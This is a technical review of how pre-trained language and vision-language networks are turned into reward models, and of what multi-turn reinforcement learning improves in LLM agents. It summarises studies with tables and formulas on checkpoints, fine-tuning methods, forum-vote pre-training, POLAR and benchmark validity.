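*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model with the algorithms GRPO, PPO and GiGPO. All three receive a score only for the outcome, but GiGPO also gives credit to individual steps by finding attempts that passed through the same state and comparing what followed. The tasks were FrozenLake, a grid game with up to 70 turns; BFCL, a test of tool use with up to 24 turns; and programming and database tasks with up to 10 turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

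| Task | Model | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 4B | 61.6 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| FrozenLake | 8B | 58.5 | 78.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| BFCL | 4B | 26.4 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 |
| BFCL | 8B | 37.8 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Programming | 4B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Programming | 8B | 56.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| Databases | 4B | 33.5 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
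| Databases | 8B | 40.8 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 45.0 |

PPO, which uses a critic, did best on the two tasks with more turns, and GRPO did best on the two shorter ones. This is consistent with the idea that giving every step equal credit gets noisier as trajectories get longer, but four tasks are too few to establish that, and they differ in many ways besides length.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the next actions of the untrained model and the GRPO-trained one in the same situations. The trained model chose better in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% in programming, but after a deliberately introduced error these figures were 65.7% and 67.3% respectively. During training on the programming task, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. A score for the outcome doesn't penalise a mistake that the agent later repairs, so training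 can improve the repairs without reducing the number of mistakes.

The weakness shows when turns are limited. With a quarter of the usual turns on FrozenLake, the smaller model solved 30.3% of tasks before training, 28.7% after GRPO, 38.4% after GiGPO and 38.5% after PPO. Exact step rewards, which can be computed for a game this simple, also helped considerably. On BFCL, where no exact step rewards exist, all three algorithms stayed below 5% with a quarter of the turns. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, score each action from 0 to 10, but its scores weren't a reliable guide across tasks.

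They got better results by changing the attempts instead of the reward. Their method, BudgetMix, varies the limit on turns from task to task during training, and an agent that runs out of turns scores zero. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model's GRPO result on FrozenLake rose from 28.7% to 37.6%, close to the GiGPO and PPO results. On BFCL it rose from 2.5% to 8.5%. The agent still received only one score per attempt, but a short limit made it harder to earn that score by repairing its own mistakes.

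## How is a pre-trained network turned into a reward model?

Most reward models for text begin as language models. The builder replaces the next-word prediction layer with a scalar head and fine-tunes the network on preference pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the default architecture.

### Replacing the last layer

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn revises these lists, and the final list for a token is its *representation*. When the model generates text, its output layer converts the latest token's representation into a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it comes next.

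A reward model needs a single number instead. *CRISP* (2026), a project on judging whether behaviour suits its cultural setting, gives the new layer as

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ the representation of the last token, $\mathbf{w}$ a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ a constant. If the representation were only three numbers long, say 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the score would be $0.2 - 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ with $b$ at zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, the representation has 2,048 numbers, so a head of this kind adds only 2,049 weights.

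During training, the same network scores both responses in a pair, and these scores replace the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant $b$ cancels in this loss, so the preference labels never affect $b$. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the labels again don't fix the zero of the scale. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the zero can also differ between prompts. A score of 5 for a maths answer and 3 for a recipe therefore doesn't show that the maths answer is better.

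### Why the last token can represent the whole text

Like the first stage of Preference Transformer, a language model normally uses causal attention, so only the last token can draw on the entire prompt and response. If a user asks for a cake recipe without nuts and the third line of the answer calls for ground almonds, the representations in the first two lines can't reflect the almonds. The last token can draw on the whole text at every layer, and the earlier tokens it attends to have already combined information from the text before them.

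The last token's representation can draw on all the text before it, but pre-training shaped it to predict what comes next, so fine-tuning has to make it encode evidence of quality as well. The last token is usually a marker that ends the response. Programs that process several texts at once pad the shorter ones with filler, which is why *CRISP* specifies the last token that isn't padding.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, in training and in use. The prefix scores that Li and colleagues used for credit assignment therefore came from positions where the model had never learned to score. *OR Else* also cuts texts off at 512 tokens and *CRISP* at 2,048, so a reward model built this way reads a whole trajectory only if it fits within the limit.

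### From the first recipes to Skywork-Reward-V2

Work on summarisation and instruction following established the practice of turning pre-trained networks into reward models. Developers traditionally started from a model that had been through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) traces this starting point to 2020 summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues.

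OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used one reward model with 6 billion weights to train policies of all sizes. A version with 175 billion weights could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which was a problem because the reward model also supplied the starting weights for PPO's critic. The reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", but starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model gave similar results. The number of passes through the data mattered much more than the choice of starting model. After more than one pass, the reward model quickly overfitted, matching the training labels better but predicting new comparisons less accurately.

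*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented recipe that hardly changed the architecture. The team trained eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, starting from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They used only the Bradley–Terry loss and allowed texts of up to 16,000 tokens. They put most of their effort into the data, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public sources and keeping 26 million.

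The selection began with about a million pairs, which the team processed in eight rounds. People checked some of the labels under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and a language model to run code. Language models labelled other pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already labelled. After each round, the team tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and added new pairs similar to them, up to eight for each wrong prediction and one for each correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without people.

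The best model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion weights and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks that test whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. The best earlier open model has 70 billion weights and averaged 73.8. In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model, but 290,000 selected pairs were enough to beat the earlier record. In another experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

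Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared reward models based on Gemma-2-27B and found that those with modified losses did worse on average than their earlier model with the plain loss. They don't claim that this holds for other base models.

### Which checkpoint to start from

Developers usually save copies of a language model, called *checkpoints*, at several stages of training. The raw checkpoint has only learned to continue text. After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train the model further on preferences, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Two groups built reward models from the same family of checkpoints, all derived from Llama 3.1 8B. Ahrabian and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench, while Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used its harder successor,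 *RewardBench 2*. Scores should therefore be compared only within a column.

| Starting checkpoint | Ahrabian and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both groups got better reward models from fine-tuned checkpoints than from the raw one. Ahrabian and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning shows the model many difficult conversations and safety questions, the two categories that improved most. Later training stages lowered the score in one study and made almost no difference in the other. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on a small dataset and warn that a larger one might give different results. Malik and colleagues used about 350,000 pairs and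 reported the best of several runs.

The model family matters too, but no family is best in every comparison. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 models and found that replacing Llama with the best model of similar size, often from the Qwen2.5 or Gemma-2 family, improved the score by 3% to 14%. With the Skywork data, however, the 8-billion-weight Llama model averaged 85.8 and the Qwen3 model of the same size 79.3. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, Llama scored about six points higher than Qwen with either of two datasets, but half a point lower with the two combined. If the budget allows, it is therefore worth testing a few base models on the actual training data.

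A third option is to start from the policy's own weights, or from a close relative. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, the supervised Tulu checkpoint, with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models from its own lineage raised that to about 60, even when their benchmark scores were mediocre. Reward models built from Llama Instruct scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO also reduced performance, but by less.

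The mismatch caused no such trouble when the reward model only chose the best of 16 finished answers. In that setting, benchmark scores predicted results well across 113 reward models, with a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished network. Their evidence comes from a single starting policy, so the effect could be weaker or stronger with other starting policies.

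### How much of the network to change

*CRISP* updates every weight in the network. This gives the labels the most influence over what the last token represents, but it takes the most memory, since the usual optimiser stores two extra numbers for each updated weight.

*OR Else* instead freezes Llama-3.2-1B, stores its weights in a compressed 4-bit form, and trains only the head. This head is larger than usual, with a middle layer of 512 units and about a million weights. Because the pre-trained network is frozen, training can't damage it, but the head can only use what the last token's representation already contains. If the frozen network doesn't carry information about the almonds forward to the last token, training the head can't recover it.

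*Adapters* are a compromise. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries. If $B$ is 2,048 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 2,048, the correction has 32,768 weights, less than 1% as many. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this design. It replaces the supervised policy's output layer with a scoring layer, trains that layer in full, and adapts the rest with LoRA. These projects use different data and base models, so their results don't show which approach is best.

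The new head needs starting values, and *CRISP* draws them at random. The risk in doing so shows up in the first training step. Let $\mathbf{h}^+$ and $\mathbf{h}^-$ be the last-token representations of the preferred and the rejected response, $\Delta$ the difference between their scores, and $\sigma(\Delta)$ the Bradley–Terry probability for that difference. Gradient descent then moves the head and the preferred response's representation in the directions

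$$\mathbf{w}: \; (1 - \sigma(\Delta))(\mathbf{h}^+ - \mathbf{h}^-), \qquad \mathbf{h}^+: \; (1 - \sigma(\Delta))\,\mathbf{w},$$

and it moves the rejected response's representation the opposite way. The head learns from the real difference between the two responses. The pre-trained network, however, receives a push along $\mathbf{w}$, which at first is just a random direction. Small starting values keep this push small. With $\mathbf{w}$ at exactly zero, the first step changes only the head, and the rest of the network starts to move once the head has picked up some information.

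A low *learning rate*, the factor that sets the size of each correction, also protects the network. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains a reward model based on a 72-billion-weight Qwen model at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. *OR Else* can use a rate 100 times higher because it keeps the pre-trained weights fixed. Developers also limit the number of passes through the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* got its best results from one pass, and *RLBFF* (2025) stops after one because Bradley–Terry models are known to overfit. Malik and colleagues found the one-pass limit too strict. Eight of their eighteen best reward models had trained for two passes, and extra passes didn't necessarily harm the policies trained with those models. Ahrabian and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and kept the copy that did best on held-out pairs. This test can miss the loss of pre-trained knowledge that the held-out pairs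 don't require.

### Keeping the original output

A builder can also leave the output layer in place and ask the language model to write a judgement, either a rating of one answer or a choice between several. Malik and colleagues tried both with general-purpose models and reported whichever worked better for each model. A rating can serve directly as a reward, but it is coarse. If all the answers to a question get 8 out of 10, GRPO has nothing to learn from. Choices can separate answers of similar quality, but they don't provide a reward for a single answer, and comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 judgements. The order of the answers may also influence the choice, so Liu, Zeng and colleagues shuffled the answers when they used language models as labellers.

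A *generative reward model* is trained to evaluate answers, typically by writing a critique and then a score based on it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that this approach failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, even though that model had worked as the base for a scalar head, and succeeded only with a related model that already reasoned before answering. Writing the critique also takes more computation than a single pass through the network.

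In the Skywork tests, the 8-billion-weight scalar model averaged 85.8, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on a benchmark of difficult questions with checkable answers, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting, while the scalar model scored 80.0. Far stronger general models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of how today's models would compare.

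Another method calculates the score from the model's probabilities, without having it generate text. The prompt ends with a question such as "Is this answer correct?", and the score depends on how likely the model is to continue with "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.62 after one answer and 0.58 after another, the first answer ranks higher, even though the model would probably write "Yes" for both. *RLBFF* trains a generative reward model that uses the logarithms of these two probabilities.

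This method is closer to a scalar head than it looks. The output layer has a list of weights $\mathbf{u}$ for every token, and a token's probability is proportional to $\exp(\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{h})$. Therefore

$$\log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Yes}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{No}})^\top \mathbf{h}_{\text{last}},$$

which is the scalar-head formula with weights that come from pre-training instead of a random draw. It can produce sensible scores before anyone has collected a preference label, provided that the model understands the question.

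Another option is an *implicit reward model*, which scores an answer by how much more likely it is under one language model than under another, on a logarithmic scale. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored single words this way in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that words both models were very unlikely to produce could get extreme scores. This happens because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. They therefore gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use.

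### Comparing an image with a sentence

Pre-trained networks can also reward a robot for matching a written description. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a sentence. Training makes the lists for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The reward for a state $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

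$$R(s) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_s \cdot \mathbf{g}}{|\mathbf{v}_s| \, |\mathbf{g}|},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the list for a picture of the state and $\mathbf{g}$ is the list for the description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Lists that point the same way give a reward of 1, and lists at right angles give 0. The method needs no preference labels and no fine-tuning.

Much of what CLIP detects in a picture, such as the colour of the floor, has nothing to do with kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a neutral description, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line in CLIP's space from it to the description of the goal. Moving the picture's list of numbers towards this line removes some of the irrelevant detail. For kneeling, this brought the rewards closer to human labels of which states counted as success.

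Even without the neutral description, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. A single rater, who was one of the researchers, counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

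The results depended heavily on the images CLIP was shown and on the size of the CLIP model. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. These figures came from the largest public CLIP model, and the robot never learned to kneel with three smaller ones.

CLIP gained some knowledge of what kneeling looks like from pre-training, but it scores each frame separately. This works for a pose, because a single picture shows whether the robot is kneeling. But a picture taken halfway through kneeling down can look exactly like one from halfway through getting up, and no single frame shows how many backflips a robot has done. Rocamonde and colleagues suggested encoding videos instead of images, and later systems such as Robometer and TOPReward use video to estimate how far a robot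 has got with a task.

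## What knowledge carries over from pre-training, and how much labelling does it save?

Developers who start from a pre-trained network assume that it already represents most of what a judge might care about, and that the labels therefore only have to show which of these things matter. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) applies this assumption to the two parts of a reward model. The language model has learned general representations of language from a huge amount of text, but the weights of the scalar head depend entirely on the preference data. The paper's method therefore freezes the language model and updates only the head while the policy trains.

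Suppose a pre-trained network represents a picture of a table with one number for how wet the table is and another for how many cups are standing. A person prefers a wet table with every cup upright to a dry table with a cup on the floor. From this one comparison, the head can learn that the fallen cup mattered more than the spill.

A direct test would train two copies of the same architecture on the same labels, one from pre-trained weights and one from random weights, then compare their accuracy on new cases and the policies trained on their scores. To find out how much labelling pre-training saves, researchers would have to repeat the test with different numbers of labels. If the pre-trained copy reached 80% accuracy with 500 comparisons and the other copy needed 5,000, pre-training would have saved 90% of the labels. Most papers report the difference in accuracy at a fixed number of labels.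 This is hard to convert into labels saved because accuracy usually rises more slowly as labels accumulate, so a two-point gap can correspond to a few hundred labels or several hundred thousand.

Few experiments cleanly compare pre-trained networks with networks that start from random weights. For text, the control is usually a network that also started as a language model but skipped one extra stage of training, so the results show only what that stage adds.

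### Representations from a game-playing agent

The closest thing to a direct test used a video game. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 9,875 hours of recorded play to imitate people's controller movements from the screen images. They then fine-tuned it on 300 recordings of one task, in which the player runs from a starting point to any of three launch pads. The agent learned to use all three pads, and the reward model was meant to make it prefer a particular one.

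The reward model took the agent's internal representation of each moment in an attempt and produced one score for the whole trajectory. A control model used random projections of the input (arbitrary mixtures of its numbers) instead. The model that used the agent's representations was more accurate at every number of comparisons tested, and its accuracy on held-out attempts passed 90% with about 100 comparisons. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many in less than an hour.

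A program labelled the attempts, ranking those that reached the chosen pad above those that didn't, and faster successes above slower ones, so the labels contained none of the mistakes that people make. The control was also weaker than a full network trained from random initial weights. It seems to have kept its random projections fixed, whereas a full network could have improved its representations during training.

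Jelley and colleagues also trained policies on the scores. Even the reward model trained on 100 comparisons was good enough to make the agent go to the left pad consistently, and more accurate reward models generally worked better. After the same amount of training, the agent reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. This was because the fine-tuned policy almost never reached that pad from the starting points on the right-hand side, which accounted for only 1% of its successful runs there. The reward model therefore had hardly any successes from those points to reward. An extra round of fine-tuning on the highest-scoring attempts solved the problem.

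*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also compares starting weights, in simulated control. One reward model was first trained to output zero on poor behaviour. Another started with all its weights set to zero, so it also output zero, but it gave much worse results. However, a network whose weights are all zero trains badly anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that pre-training gave the reward model useful knowledge.

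### Practising on forum votes

Internet forums contain millions of judgements that developers can collect for free. In *preference-model pre-training*, a language model is trained on these judgements before it is trained on the real labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) then fine-tuned their models on small datasets for other tasks: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, and making five kinds of ethical judgement.

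With 500 labelled pairs, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion weights, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less.

Askell and colleagues also got better results from the forum data by splitting each pair of answers into two comparisons than by training the model to rank the preferred answer higher. If forum users preferred answer A to answer B, the model learned to score A with the tag "good" above A with the tag "bad", and B with the tag "bad" above B with the tag "good". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, this version was about five percentage points more accurate on average than the one trained on rankings, and after 5,000 pairs it was about two points more accurate. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a fixed order of texts, which it may have to unlearn when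 the new labels follow different standards.

Four years later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach in *WorldPM*, training Qwen2.5 models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes. They then fine-tuned these models, and models that had skipped this stage, on three public preference datasets. The table shows the models' average scores on 18 accuracy tests, after a correction for length and formatting.

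| Labels used for fine-tuning | 7B, no forum stage | 7B, forum stage | 72B, no forum stage | 72B, forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

The smaller model did about as well with the forum stage and 7,000 labels as with 800,000 labels and no forum stage. The three labelled datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this comparison doesn't show how many labels the forum data replaced. Trained annotators following guidelines produced HelpSteer2, and without the forum stage, moving from its 7,000 labels to UltraFeedback's 100,000 raised the smaller model's average by less than a point. A better test would use random subsets of a single dataset.

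The benefit was largest with the fewest labels. For the 72-billion-weight model, it fell from 3.3 points to 0.3 as the datasets grew. With the largest dataset, the forum stage lowered that model's score on seven of the 18 tests. For the smaller model, the benefit fell from 2.6 points to 1.2 and then levelled off.

The forum votes were also useful outside their own subjects. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models, each on 800,000 pairs from a different source, and tested them on RewardBench without further fine-tuning. The model trained on pairs from the whole of Stack Exchange scored 84.4 and the one trained on its mathematics board alone scored 83.3, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Some of what people look for in an answer to a maths question apparently also applies to general conversation.

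*GRAM* (2025) separates general knowledge from knowledge of the subject more directly. All its reward models trained on the same 5,000 labelled summaries, but some first trained on 100,000 unlabelled examples. Without the unlabelled examples, accuracy was 56.5%, not far above guessing. It rose to 67.4% when the unlabelled examples contained no summaries, 71.6% when they were a general mixture that included some, and 74.7% when they were all pairs of summaries. Unlabelled examples without summaries therefore produced about 60% of the full gain.

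### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called POLAR in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. It pre-trains a network to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts, a task that involves no judgement of quality.

The procedure starts with an opening passage $p$ of up to 1,024 tokens. One model writes two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a different model writes another, $B_1$. The network reads the passage, $A_1$ as a reference, and one of the other two as a candidate, and outputs a score $r$. It should give $A_2$ a higher score than $B_1$, so the loss is

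$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with texts labelled by authorship instead of preference. A program can track which model wrote each text, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens of such data with 184 models, including 78 checkpoints from the training of a single model.

Dou and colleagues trained POLAR starting from InternLM2.5 language models rather than random weights. Those models had already learned, by predicting text, which words are likely to come next. POLAR's task requires noticing how two plausible continuations of the same passage differ, so the two kinds of training complement each other.

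The argument for using authorship to judge quality comes from a standard result about training language models. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under this combined objective, then for any one prompt

$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau)} + \text{constant}.$$

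The reward is high for answers that the target policy is much more likely to write than the initial policy is. A developer who has a good reference answer can therefore get a rough reward from a network that measures how similar another answer's author is to the reference's author.

Some human labels are still necessary, because two answers can differ in ways that nobody cares about. For fine-tuning, one model writes three answers to a prompt and a person ranks them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because the same model wrote all three, the network can no longer rely on recognising the author and has to learn which differences matter to people.

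Dou and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training the same policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, with different reward models. The table gives the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks, which was 56.49 before this training.

| Reward model | 1.8B weights | 7B weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human labels and a reference | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Human labels, a reference and POLAR pre-training | 62.60 | 63.18 |

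POLAR pre-training added 3.2 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger one. This comes close to the second half of the direct test, since the labels and architecture stayed the same and the outcome was the trained policy's quality. But the control presumably also started from InternLM2.5, so the gain again comes from an extra stage of pre-training. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers directly gave 56.44, no better than before, so having good answers to copy doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

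The comparison with other groups' reward models is harder to interpret. On science and engineering questions, POLAR's 7-billion-weight model agreed with human preferences 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best competitor. POLAR used the top-ranked answer as a reference. Dou and colleagues tested the competitors with and without this answer in the prompt and counted the better result, but ordinary reward models haven't been trained to use a reference.

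Savings in labels also have to be weighed against the other work and computation a method requires. POLAR needs a reference answer, written by a person or a strong model, for each prompt used to train the policy, and generating its pre-training data takes a great deal of computation. In preliminary tests, references from different prompts with a similar line of reasoning also worked, so fewer references might need to be written.

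### Larger networks and the skills of the base model

If reward models draw on knowledge from pre-training, larger pre-trained networks should make better ones. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) found that larger versions of CLIP, an image-and-caption model, made better reward models without fine-tuning. CLIP compared the current picture with the goal and several other possible goals, and the agent received a reward of 1 if the probability of the right goal passed a threshold.

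In a simulated house where the agent had to find, lift and move objects, increasing the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion weights improved the trade-off between rewarding failures and missing successes. Agents trained with the larger models also earned more of the true reward, which they never saw during training. The models also differed in the design of their image networks, so size may not explain the whole improvement. But Rocamonde and colleagues found a similar effect, as their humanoid learned to kneel only when the largest CLIP model supplied the reward.

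The wording of the goal affected how much of this knowledge was usable. On a simulated phone, goals written as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than goals written as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and seldom give instructions.

For text, the effect of model size depends on what the reward model has to judge. As Wang and colleagues added forum data, models of every size got better at rejecting well-written answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests with a correct answer, such as maths, programming and science, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some but got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all.

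More forum data didn't improve any of the models on tests of people's tastes. Style may be part of the reason, because the models relied less on length and formatting as they were given more data, while some of the judges whose choices made up the tests favoured long answers. After a correction for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but extra forum data still didn't help. More forum votes may teach a model to recognise correct answers without bringing it closer to a particular group's tastes.

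POLAR's pre-training loss also fell with size, in proportion to $N^{-0.0425}$ for models with between 50 million and a billion weights, where $N$ is the number of weights. A model ten times as large has a loss about 9% lower. The measurements cover only the pre-training task, so they don't show how much better the larger model predicts human preferences.

A smaller base model with the right skills can still produce a better reward model than a larger one. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a model known for its maths, judged maths answers better than those built from Llama models with 70 billion weights. No choice of preference data they tried had a comparable effect. Ahrabian and colleagues found that a base model's scores on many ordinary benchmarks correlate strongly with the quality of the reward model built from it, but the scores weren't enough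 to identify the best base model.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

Nearly all the label-efficiency results above measure accuracy on comparisons, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In the tests by Dou and colleagues, the reward models without POLAR pre-training were competitive at predicting preferences and fell behind only when used to train policies. The two sizes of POLAR model were also about equally accurate, but a Llama policy averaged 52.71 after training with the smaller one and 56.33 with the larger.

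Other developers had already noticed the problem. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) concludes that existing benchmarks don't accurately predict how well a policy will perform after training with a given reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. One possible cause is that developers had begun to tune their reward models to the benchmark.

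Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, while another gives them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, so they are equally accurate. But if training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the difference of 0.01 may be too small to outweigh the penalty. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues, who found that both accuracy and the spread of scores affect training.

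RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, is harder than its predecessor because the reward model usually has to pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. One part also measures how far apart the scores are. For a request such as "name a colour of the rainbow", the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers.

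Even so, benchmark scores only roughly predicted PPO results. Very low scores coincided with weaker policies, but reward models that matched the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to about the same result, close to what DPO achieved with the same preference data.

The mismatched reward models were built from Llama Instruct, which comes from the same raw Llama 3.1 checkpoint as the Tulu policy, so sharing a base didn't prevent the problem. Changing the strength of the penalty didn't remove it, and other benchmarks predicted it no better. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so they left out families such as Qwen.

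Dou and colleagues paired reward models with policies from the same family and from different ones, and their results show no such pattern. The 72-billion-weight reward model of Wang and colleagues, which is built on Qwen2.5, raised the average score of an InternLM policy by 4.0 points, a Qwen policy of similar size by 3.9 and a Llama policy by 2.3. POLAR's larger model, built on InternLM, helped the Llama policy most, by 9.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the InternLM policy. The Llama policy also started with the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve. These experiments weren't designed to test the effect of family, but they make it unlikely that a reward model must come from the policy's own family to be useful.

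## Can a pre-trained model watch a whole physical task and grade it?

Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, can now grade short robot tasks well enough to train a robot. In a comparison on two tasks, though, robots trained on human grades still performed better. The models are less dependable when a robot drops something and tries again, partly because training videos are often labelled as if progress rises steadily from the first frame to the last.

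### Marking moments in one recording

In 2022 DeepMind built a reward model that reads the history and starts from pre-trained weights. The agent it scores acts in a simulated house, where a person might ask it to put the tissue roll on the bathtub or count the chairs. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, began with an agent that had learned by imitating recordings of people, and wanted to improve it with human judgements. Each five-minute session had its own room, conversation and requests, so people often couldn't sensibly judge which of two sessions had gone better. Starting both sessions identically would help only briefly, because they soon diverge.

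They therefore collected comparisons between moments of the same session. Raters watched a recording from the agent's viewpoint and marked the moments when it moved towards or away from the goal. If the request was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, the agent earned positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It earned negative marks for picking up something else or wandering into another room. Raters left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode, and most episodes had a single rater. In some recordings, a second person took control whenever the agent failed, so the data also included mistakes followed by corrections.

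The reward model gives every prefix a number $U$, called its utility. Training takes the utility $U_1$ at one moment and $U_2$ at a later one, and the loss depends on the marks between them:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(U_2 - U_1) & \text{if all the marks are positive} \\ -\log \sigma(U_1 - U_2) & \text{if all the marks are negative} \\ C\,(U_2 - U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks} \end{cases}$$

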